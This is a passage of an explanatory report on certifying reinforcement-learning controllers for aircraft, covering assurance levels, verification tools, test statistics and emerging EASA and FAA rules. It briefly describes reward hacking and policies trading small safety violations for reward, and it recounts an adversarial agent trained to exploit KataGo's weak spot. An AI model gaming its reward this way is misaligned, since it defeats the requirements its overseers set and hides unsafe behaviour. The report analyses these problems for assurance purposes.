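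|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, with discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor, with slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No set share of the code |

Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 800 feet with its landing gear up. One line of code checks both conditions. At level C, a single test at 500 feet with the gear up is enough, because it runs the line and sounds the warning. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent, such as 1,000 feet with the gear down. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the code would still pass both tests. Level A needs tests at 500 feet with the gear up, at 500 feet with the gear down and at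 1,000 feet with the gear up. Either of the last two would expose the mistake.

DO-178C sets no failure probability for software. A programming mistake, such as a mistyped "or", causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, so the standard focuses on finding mistakes. The assurance level determines how thoroughly engineers must check for them.

### Weights match no requirement

Coverage measurements provide almost no information about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so one test can reach 100 per cent coverage. The code is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on the weights. The Delft team's drone-racing policy has roughly 10,000 weights. A reviewer could read them all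 without learning which ones keep the drone from hitting the gates, or whether some produce unintended behaviour.

Engineers can treat the whole network as one component and trace requirements to its inputs and outputs. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard for machine learning, describes this approach. The draft standard groups one or more models with the data processing they need, and treats the group as a single unit for assurance. Developers then have to justify the data, the training process and the measured performance.

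Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, report that the FAA approved the company's method of compliance for a neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA did not relax the ordinary requirements for the network's level. But this case was easy because the network performed a level D function, the pilot made every decision, and engineers could check its outputs against those of the slower algorithm it replaced. Engineers often have no such reference answers for a policy trained by reward.

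The traceability problem comes from representing the policy as a neural network, and using a table instead can remove it. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, note that engineers can list every state and its action in a table. An inspector could check all 162 entries of the pole-balancing table in an afternoon.

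ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers set costs for collisions and needless alerts, then used dynamic programming to calculate a large table of advisories. RTCA, an American standards body for avionics, published a performance standard for the system in 2020. Other researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how a verification program proved ten safety properties of those networks. Engineers can therefore examine a policy that came from costs and rewards, but the designers of ACAS Xu had a model with known transition probabilities, so the system never had to explore.

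### Good averages and hidden weak spots

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that no finite set of tests can cover every input to a neural network. The same is true of ordinary software, but its code shows which inputs are handled the same way. In the landing-gear check, for example, 400 and 500 feet follow the same path through the code, so one test can stand for many altitudes. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but testers can't tell from its code where that stops being true.

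EASA's guidance requires developers to give a measurable limit on how much worse a model may do on new data. Such limits normally apply to average error under conditions like those in the tests. Suppose a policy fails on one flight in 10,000, when gusts arrive in a particular pattern. If the hills around one airport produce that pattern every afternoon, the policy will fail there every afternoon, even though the average was correct.

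The Go program KataGo shows how large such a weak spot can be. It learned mostly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues took a fixed version of KataGo and trained a second agent only to beat it. This adversarial policy won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Its main tactic was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the group before KataGo reacted. A strong amateur learned the tactic and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

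Self-play had not corrected the mistake, probably because KataGo's own games rarely led to such positions. In 2024 many of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

The 97 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often a flight controller would fail, because the adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for a very large number of games, and weather does not adapt to exploit a policy's weaknesses. That difference is less reassuring for aircraft that share the air with other aircraft or may come under attack. It also doesn't remove the certification problem, because the assurance level depends on how bad a failure could be, and KataGo's excellent average performance had not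 revealed this one.

Image classifiers have weak spots too, and tiny changes to a picture can make them misread it. The Go adversary used only legal moves to lead KataGo into positions it handled badly, without altering KataGo's inputs.

### A reward is not a requirement

Learned policies share some problems with other neural networks, such as those that recognise runways in camera images. Their weights cannot be traced to requirements, and they have hidden weak spots. Training by reward adds other difficulties, starting with how the goal is specified. A requirement sets a limit that a tester can check, but a reward only penalises breaking that limit, so a policy may still break it if doing so earns more reward overall.

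A policy may therefore run a small risk of breaking the limit to save a little time, just as the driving rewards made frequent crashes worth accepting. The designers may also have left something out of the reward, which can lead to reward hacking.

Developers can test the policy against requirements from the hazard analysis, much as Imrie and colleagues recommend, rather than rely on the reward as evidence. Such requirements are easier to write for control than for vision. "Pull no more than 4 g" or "keep the plasma within 2 cm of its target shape" takes one line, but nobody can write down everything that makes a shape a pedestrian, so developers of vision systems rely on labelled examples.

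This works well for limits but less well for everything else the policy does. Developers often choose reinforcement learning because they can't specify the right behaviour, such as how a robot should place its feet on rubble. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down step by step. Where the requirements have a gap, the reward determines what the policy does.

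### No fixed dataset to audit

EASA's guidance for supervised learning treats the dataset almost as part of the design. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that their data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and must be able to trace a finished model back to the raw data.

An agent that learns by acting has no such dataset at the start. PPO discards each batch of experience after using it. Developers could store every batch, but the nearly one billion steps used to train the humanoid robot TOCABI, for example, would have no labels to check.

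The simulator is better to audit. It is ordinary software, so engineers can write requirements for it and compare its output with measurements from the real machine. It can also simulate an engine failure in a snowstorm on demand, while a recording contains only what happened. Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to list the uncertainties and disturbances the policy will face, and to compare the range of states in the simulator with the range expected in service.

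Even with a good simulator, an agent may get too little practice in some states, because its own actions determine which states it visits. If it learns early to avoid steep banks, for example, it will get little practice in recovering from them. An auditor therefore needs a record of which states the agent visited during training and which policy it was following at the time, because states it visited only under an early, clumsy policy may have had little influence on the final one.

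### Safe actions can add up to an unsafe flight

A single action by a controller often can't be judged right or wrong on its own, the way a vision system's answer about one image can. In November 2001, the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 pushed the rudder pedals hard in alternating directions after flying into another jet's wake. The resulting loads broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The design rules of the time covered one full push of the pedals but not a rapid series in opposite directions.

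One mistake can also lead to more, as it can with copied policies, so testers have to examine whole sequences, which takes a lot of testing. A frozen policy that always responds the same way follows only one path from a given start if nothing disturbs it. But if one of three gusts strikes at each of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰ possible flights, or about 3.5 billion.

This objection also applies to conventional autopilots, which engineers judge by whole flights and regulators have certified for decades. It applies to feedback control in general, including policies trained by imitation. But when a machine is nearly linear, designers of conventional controllers can calculate how much delay or modelling error the controller tolerates before it becomes unstable, which covers many sequences at once. Such a simple calculation is rarely possible for a large neural network.

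Reinforcement learning maximises the return over many steps, so it can also encourage behaviour that looks wrong for a while, such as passing through a bad state to reach a better one. Ribeiro and colleagues want developers to declare such states in advance and assess their risk, and would not allow states close to fatal ones in safety-critical uses. They accept that blocking states limits exploration and may make the policy less effective.

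### Every training run produces a new policy

When a programmer corrects one line of ordinary code, most of the program stays the same, so engineers can concentrate on the parts the change affects. But retraining a network can change its response in every state, because all states share the same weights. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat a retrained policy as a new model, which needs a new certificate if it is used for safety-critical work.

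Even repeating the training with the same settings can give a different result. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on the Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed by a statistically significant amount, and a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different algorithms.

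Supervised learning results also vary with the random seed, but every run uses the same data. In reinforcement learning, chance differences early in training affect which states the agent visits, and so change the data it learns from next.

An authority can reasonably reply that it certifies a particular set of weights, which don't change once the developer freezes them. If a developer trains ten policies and submits the best, that policy needs fresh tests, because the best of ten scores is partly due to luck.

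Seed variation is a bigger problem for aviation standards, which rely heavily on evidence that developers followed a sound process. If the same process produces a robot that walks steadily with one seed and one that falls with another, proof that developers followed it is little help in determining which one they got.

### Requirements proposed for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro and colleagues turned many of these concerns into draft requirements. Their four levels are similar to those for ordinary software, but also depend on how much authority the policy has. An applicant must meet the requirements for its own level and all lower ones. The table lists some of the requirements.

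| Level | Training environment | Actions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares it a fair representation of real conditions | The most common states lead to no forbidden action | The applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | A simulator with proven similarity to real conditions | Common sequences of actions are also acceptable | Extensive robustness tests |
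| B | The main uncertainties are tested and validated | No temporary bad states | New certification |
| A | A real but safe environment, or a highly accurate simulator, covering all uncertainties | Safeguards catch bad actions, with plans for what happens next | New certification after any change |

Ribeiro and colleagues' strictest rule applies to neural networks at levels A and B. Because nobody can fully explain or predict these networks' actions, they would be allowed to operate only in combinations of state and action that developers have already tested. Taken literally, this would prevent almost any aircraft from flying under such a policy, since continuous sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly. Testing a grid of states would be more practical but still slow. At a million checks a second, the grid of 3.9 × 10¹³ points for an aircraft with eight state variables would take about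 15 months, and the states between the points would remain untested.

The draft is useful because it names things that rules for supervised learning leave out, such as the simulated environment and the order of actions. It is presented as a first step and had not yet been applied to a real product.

### European rules in December 2026

Europe has no binding aviation rules written for reinforcement learning. The joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover only supervised learning in its first issue, and only models that don't change in use. Developers can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. The two organizations plan to add reinforcement learning in a second issue. The European working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement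 learning.

EASA is writing its own rules in response to the EU's AI Act. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to come later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The EASA terms of reference for this work build on the second edition of the agency's concept paper, which concentrated on supervised learning. The third edition, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June, addresses reinforcement learning, but only as non-binding guidance.

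| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft; target date moved from June to 31 December 2026 | Excluded; gap analysis due by 30 June 2027 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | Left for later |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Addressed |

In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

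Proposed Issue 03 also covers advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. This matters for learned control because nobody can approve each command of a policy that acts 500 times a second. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, the paper uses a precise description of the operating domain in place of tracing behaviour to requirements. The summary also describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for systems shown to make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

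Until the rules are complete, EASA can handle early applications individually through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning, and nothing at level A or B. They add that a learned component isn't assigned a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. Putting a safety filter around a policy therefore doesn't automatically make the policy easier to certify.

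A frozen policy trained in a simulator meets the condition that the model must not change in use, but it wasn't trained by supervised learning. A developer might try to meet that requirement by training a second network to copy the policy's actions. An auditor could then inspect a fixed, labelled dataset. But the labels would be the policy's own actions, so the auditor would still have to find out whether those actions were right.

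### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. A company proposes a system, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence the system needs, as Collins did for its altitude adviser. The agency's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with functions where failure would do little harm, and with models that stay fixed in use. It also suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

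According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. The FAA's preference could help reinforcement learning, since a policy's unusual training would matter less if the agency mainly judged how the trained policy behaves.

Some of the properties the FAA lists for measurement are defined for supervised learning. For example, the FAA defines precision as how closely a model's output agrees with the expected output in the data. When a policy is trained by reward, the data contain no expected output. Applicants would have to replace this measure with one based on whole flights, such as the largest deviation from a planned path, and persuade the agency to accept it.

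### A road-vehicle standard for comparison

Road-vehicle engineers can use UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. Developers must also keep checking the argument against what happens on the road. The standard doesn't prescribe a design method or set a minimum performance level.

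This approach does not exclude reinforcement learning. A developer could cite simulator checks, road tests and an independent braking system as evidence that a learned policy is safe, as long as they also address how each might fail. But two competent assessors may disagree about how much evidence is enough, whereas an aviation standard gives them a common list of objectives.

UL 4600 also has a different legal role, since meeting it doesn't amount to certification by an authority. US car makers declare for themselves that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA before its product enters service. Even so, Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the sources that the committee writing ED-324 has considered.

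## What evidence of safety can be given for a trained policy?

Engineers can support the safety case for a learned policy with tests, simulations and mathematical proofs. The most direct evidence comes from freezing the policy, running it for a long time and counting its failures.

### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a policy has a probability p of failing in any hour of use. The chance that it completes n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which gives

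n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

In aviation, the acceptable failure rate depends on how serious the failure would be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours for minor failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload. Testers can demonstrate that rate with 3,000 failure-free hours. The usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the developers retrained the policy to fix the fault, the count would start again.

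Aircraft engineers have so far applied these numerical limits to hardware and not to software. Pai expects authorities to require them for learned components too. A frozen network doesn't fail at random, as a worn part might, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Its failure probability depends on how often the inputs it gets wrong occur:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

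Pai's example is a camera system that detects no-entry signs at airports, so each x is an image. For a policy, x would usually have to be a whole flight, because testers often can't judge an action on its own. In both cases, test hours are good evidence only if they contain the same mix of conditions as real use.

Developers set out those conditions in the operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often give a range for each condition but not how the conditions depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. They propose building the domain from recorded data instead. Their method scores a new condition between 0 and 1 for its similarity to each record, then combines the scores:

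α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

If two records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give zero, α is 0.7. The condition belongs to the domain if α reaches a chosen threshold. A monitor could use the same calculation to warn that an aircraft is leaving its operating domain. The score measures only how closely a condition resembles the recorded ones, so the policy may still handle a high-scoring condition badly.

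### Making rare failures common

Simulation speeds up testing, but not by enough. The nearly one billion steps that TOCABI's developers used for training amount to about 2,200 hours of walking. A test of that length with no failures would support a claim that the policy fails at most about once every 730 hours.

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous conditions more frequent and corrects for the change. Importance sampling weights each simulated run by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

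Suppose a drone crashes only if strong gusts strike at three particular moments in a flight, and each gust has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000. The true crash rate is one in a billion flights. If the program raises the chance of each gust to 1 in 2, one simulated flight in eight crashes. Weighting each crash by (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, brings the average back to one in a billion. With 1,000 simulated flights, the typical error in this estimate is about 8 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 billion flights to match that precision.

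Another method, called splitting, saves the runs that come closest to failure and starts several new runs from their closest points, much as Go-Explore returns to promising places. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the chance of getting through nine stages is one in a billion, but a rough estimate of that chance takes only a few hundred runs per stage.

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, and corrected for how rarely such situations occur. They reported that this reduced testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

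The estimate is accurate only if the simulator's probabilities are. If each gust on the drone's route really has a chance of 1 in 500, the true crash rate is eight times the estimate. If one strong gust raises the chance of the next to 1 in 100, and the second does the same for the third, the true rate is 100 times the estimate. The method also can't find a failure that the simulator leaves out, such as a frozen sensor. Small differences between the simulator and reality that hardly affect average performance can therefore greatly distort the estimated crash rate.

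### Proving limits on a network's output

Tests check a policy one situation at a time, while formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region, including untested ones.

Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). Its output is

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 5 when x is between 0 and 2. The simplest method bounds each unit separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −2 and 6. The upper bound of 6 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together.

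A verifier can then split the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below that point y is 3x, which lies between 0 and 3. Above it y is x + 2, which lies between 3 and 4. The output therefore never exceeds 4, which proves the property.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain that leading tools combine both ideas by calculating linear bounds for the whole network, then splitting the region or fixing a unit as on or off wherever the bounds are too loose. Graphics processors can work on many of these smaller problems at once. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

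A proof may also not quite match the program that runs on the machine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every number. Different software can round differently, so an output proved to be just within a safety limit may fall outside it in operation. Verifiers can also contain mistakes, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one.

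The best-known early test in this field was the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its table of advisories, computed by dynamic programming, took up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, to reproduce an early version of the table.

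In 2017, the verification program Reluplex proved ten properties, including that, within a stated range of distances, a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers one advisory at a time, so it doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart after a series of them.

### Following the loop

To check safety over a series of actions, engineers use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states and calculate a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine could be in one step later, then repeat the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for all the steps they calculated.

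The sets can grow even when the policy keeps the machine stable. Take the one-variable machine s′ = 1.1s + a with the policy a = −0.7s, starting anywhere between −1 and 1. After one step, the true range shrinks to ±0.4. A tool that bounds the machine and the policy separately would add ±1.1 and ±0.7 to get ±1.8. After ten steps its range would be about ±357, while the true state would be almost zero. Better tools track how the action depends on the state, but some overestimation remains and builds up over time.

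*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the tasks last between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The longest task that any tool verified lasts 20 seconds. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Hidden layers | Length | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
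| Robot avoids an obstacle | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | All four tools proved at least one version |
| Drone climbs to a set height | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Cart balances a pole | Not stated | 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller range of starts |
| Spacecraft approaches another | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | No tool proved it |

For the cart and pole, the proof using the tool CORA worked only with the starting range of each of the four state variables cut to 40 per cent of its original width, so it covers less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states. Simulations suggest that the spacecraft controller, which was trained by reinforcement learning, works, but the sets of possible states that the tools computed grew too large to prove it. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft, which makes the requirement harder to check.

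Training can make a policy easier to verify. On the obstacle task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only about 2 seconds to verify one trained on small sets of states instead of single points.

One benchmark tests a simplified collision-avoidance system, VerticalCAS, in a closed loop for ten seconds. An aircraft is descending towards another and must stay more than 100 feet above it. When the pilot responded in the worst allowed way, two tools proved the requirement for the gentlest of four descents and found violations for the other three. In the steepest descent, even the strongest climb that the benchmark allows comes too late, so that violation doesn't necessarily show a fault in the system's neural networks.

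Akinwande and colleagues tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from the 2025 set, simplified to discrete time steps. Eight of the systems met their requirements. CLIPPER proved this for six of them, over as many as 50 steps, but could not prove it for the drone or the spacecraft.

The Delft racing policy has only 192 hidden units, well within the size that reachability tools can handle. But a proof covering its two-lap semi-final would have to follow about 8,300 decisions, and would also need equations for the air around the drone and the errors in its position estimate. Reachability results hold only for the equations, starting states and length of time that engineers put into the calculation.

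### Certificates with no time limit

A Lyapunov function, which is a measure of distance from the target, can remove the time limit. If its value falls at every step from every state in a region, the machine keeps settling towards the target for as long as it runs. The verifier then has to check only one step, but from every state in the region.

Suppose the one-variable machine keeps the policy a = −0.7s, but its motor can push by at most 1 unit. Engineers propose V = s² as a certificate. From s = 5, the next state is 4.5, so V falls from 25 to about 20. From s = 12, the next state is 12.2, so V rises. The certificate is therefore valid only for deviations below 10.

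Such a function is hard to find by hand for most machines, so researchers train a second network to represent it:

1. The program trains the network to meet the conditions at many sample states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks them.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again. If it proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

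Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used a loop of this kind in 2019 to learn a controller and its Lyapunov function together. The verifier checks the result, so nobody has to trust the training.

A barrier certificate shows that the machine never enters a dangerous state, whether or not it settles. It is a function that is positive in all starting states and negative in all dangerous ones, and the policy's actions must never change its value from positive to negative. A safety filter uses similar mathematics to correct the policy's actions, whereas a certificate proves that the policy is safe without correction.

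These proofs still depend on the model of the machine, and they become harder with more state variables because the conditions must hold throughout a larger space. If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may still be safe, since a suitable function may exist that the program did not find.

### Storing the network's mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in 2026, develops a different remedy that researchers first proposed in 2021. It applies when engineers already have a table of correct answers and want a network only to save memory. A safety net works as follows:

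1. The program trains a network to reproduce the table.
2. It compares the network with the table at every entry.
3. It stores each entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the sensor readings to the nearest entry and looks in the smaller table first. If the entry isn't there, it uses the network's answer.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every entry, however poor the network is. A better network only makes the smaller table shorter. The study tested this on simplified versions of horizontal and vertical collision avoidance:

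| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to check | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB, and the aircraft needs just one advisory per second.

The guarantee covers the table's entries but not the states between them. In the horizontal table, the entries for direction to the other aircraft are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. The 2021 version checked whole regions between entries, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. Safety nets also can't show that the original table is right. They are little use for a walking robot, because nobody has a table of correct steps to compare the policy with.

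### An assurance case for a delivery vehicle

Tests and proofs become an assurance case only when developers connect them to stated requirements. Imrie and colleagues set out a six-stage method for this, called AMLAS-RL, and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The stages are:

1. Define the system, its operating domain and its safety requirements.
2. Turn these into requirements for the learned policy.
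3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Carry out the separate verification.
6. Test the policy as part of the whole system.

If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

The vehicle had enough energy for 250 time steps to reach its goal. Its surroundings contained an obstacle and several unsafe zones. It received reward for getting closer to the goal and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The developers tested the policy with everything placed at random, and it passed.

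The independent team's verification plan, which the developers could not see, included 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Check | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| 500 verification trials, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
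| 250 verification trials, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Trials with random placement had hidden this weakness because few of them begin there. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3 and reconsidering the training and test plans. They also suggest that developers could later add a shield to override unsafe actions.

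The evidence about unsafe zones is stronger than the evidence about success. The success rate of 60.8 per cent over 500 trials has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the rate of 57.6 per cent over 250 trials has a margin of about 6, so in both cases the true rate could be above or below 60 per cent. If the true rate was 60.8 per cent, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle met the requirement.

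The average time in unsafe zones can also conceal violations, because the requirement limits the time spent there in each mission. If a quarter of the missions spent 50 steps there and the rest spent 4, the average would be 15.5 steps, the same as in the random trials.

The mathematical model adds less evidence of safety than it seems to. It reduces the vehicle's situation to a few quantities, such as remaining energy and distance from the obstacle. Its probabilities come from trials, so it has the same sampling errors and the same shortage of starts near the obstacle. The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results suggest that this is only a slip in the paper, but a model checker can also prove a requirement that was written wrongly.

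### Matching the evidence to the risk

AMLAS-RL organises the evidence but leaves developers to decide how much is enough. The Delft proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues instead ties the amount of evidence to its four levels of severity and authority. Besides the requirements for the training environment, the actions and retraining, it sets these:

| Level | Simulated version of the machine | Hazards and rare events |
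|---|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares it a fair copy | Tests cover a fair number of cases |
| C | Example cases show that it is a fair copy | Extensive tests cover the expected range of use |
| B | It is highly faithful, and safeguards detect when the real machine performs differently | Safeguards protect against rare events |
| A | Training uses real data from the machine, and safeguards limit the policy's control if performance changes | Tests include the worst cases, and safeguards predict future hazards |

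The delivery vehicle would fail at level C if its expected use includes starting near an obstacle. A policy that only advises a person may belong to a lower level than one that acts alone, since the person can catch some of its mistakes.

The requirements contain no failure rates or numbers of trials, so an applicant and an authority could disagree about what "extensive" means. Ribeiro and colleagues also call for rare-event simulation without recommending a method. Meeting the requirements would show that the applicant had looked for the main dangers, but it wouldn't establish a particular level of risk.

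### An air traffic control adviser

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes how a learned policy might enter service as an adviser, recommending turns and altitude changes to keep aircraft apart. The agent comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages air traffic over the UK. It learned with PPO in a simulator of London's airspace that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

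The case study describes a supervised trial with a frozen policy as a plausible future scenario. The trial has not taken place, and the agent still runs only in simulation. A human controller would approve, change or reject every recommendation and remain responsible for all instructions to pilots. A safety officer would watch, and the system would record each recommendation and the controller's response.

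Before the trial, the agent would take an adapted version of NATS's controller training course, and certified assessors would grade its performance. The case study is inconsistent about whether the agent has already passed. The exam can show that the agent handles the exercises well, but examiners designed the original for people. Unlike a human trainee, a neural network may be unable to explain its decisions, and assessors cannot be as confident that it will cope with a situation similar to one it has handled well.

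A sudden drop in the value estimate from the agent's critic may mean that the traffic is becoming harder to manage, so it could serve as a warning. But the estimate measures expected reward, which also depends on keeping aircraft close to their planned routes and avoiding too many instructions. Researchers would have to compare the estimate with real outcomes before controllers could rely on it.

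Human supervision would make the trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If the controller rejects a dangerous recommendation, the aircraft stay apart, so the safety record reflects the controller and the agent together. Evaluators would have to judge the agent's recommendations separately from the outcomes. Controllers may also pay less attention if the agent is nearly always right, and both they and the agent could miss an out-of-date radar feed. Even a year of continuous operation without an unsafe recommendation would only support the claim that such recommendations occur less than about once every 2,900 hours.
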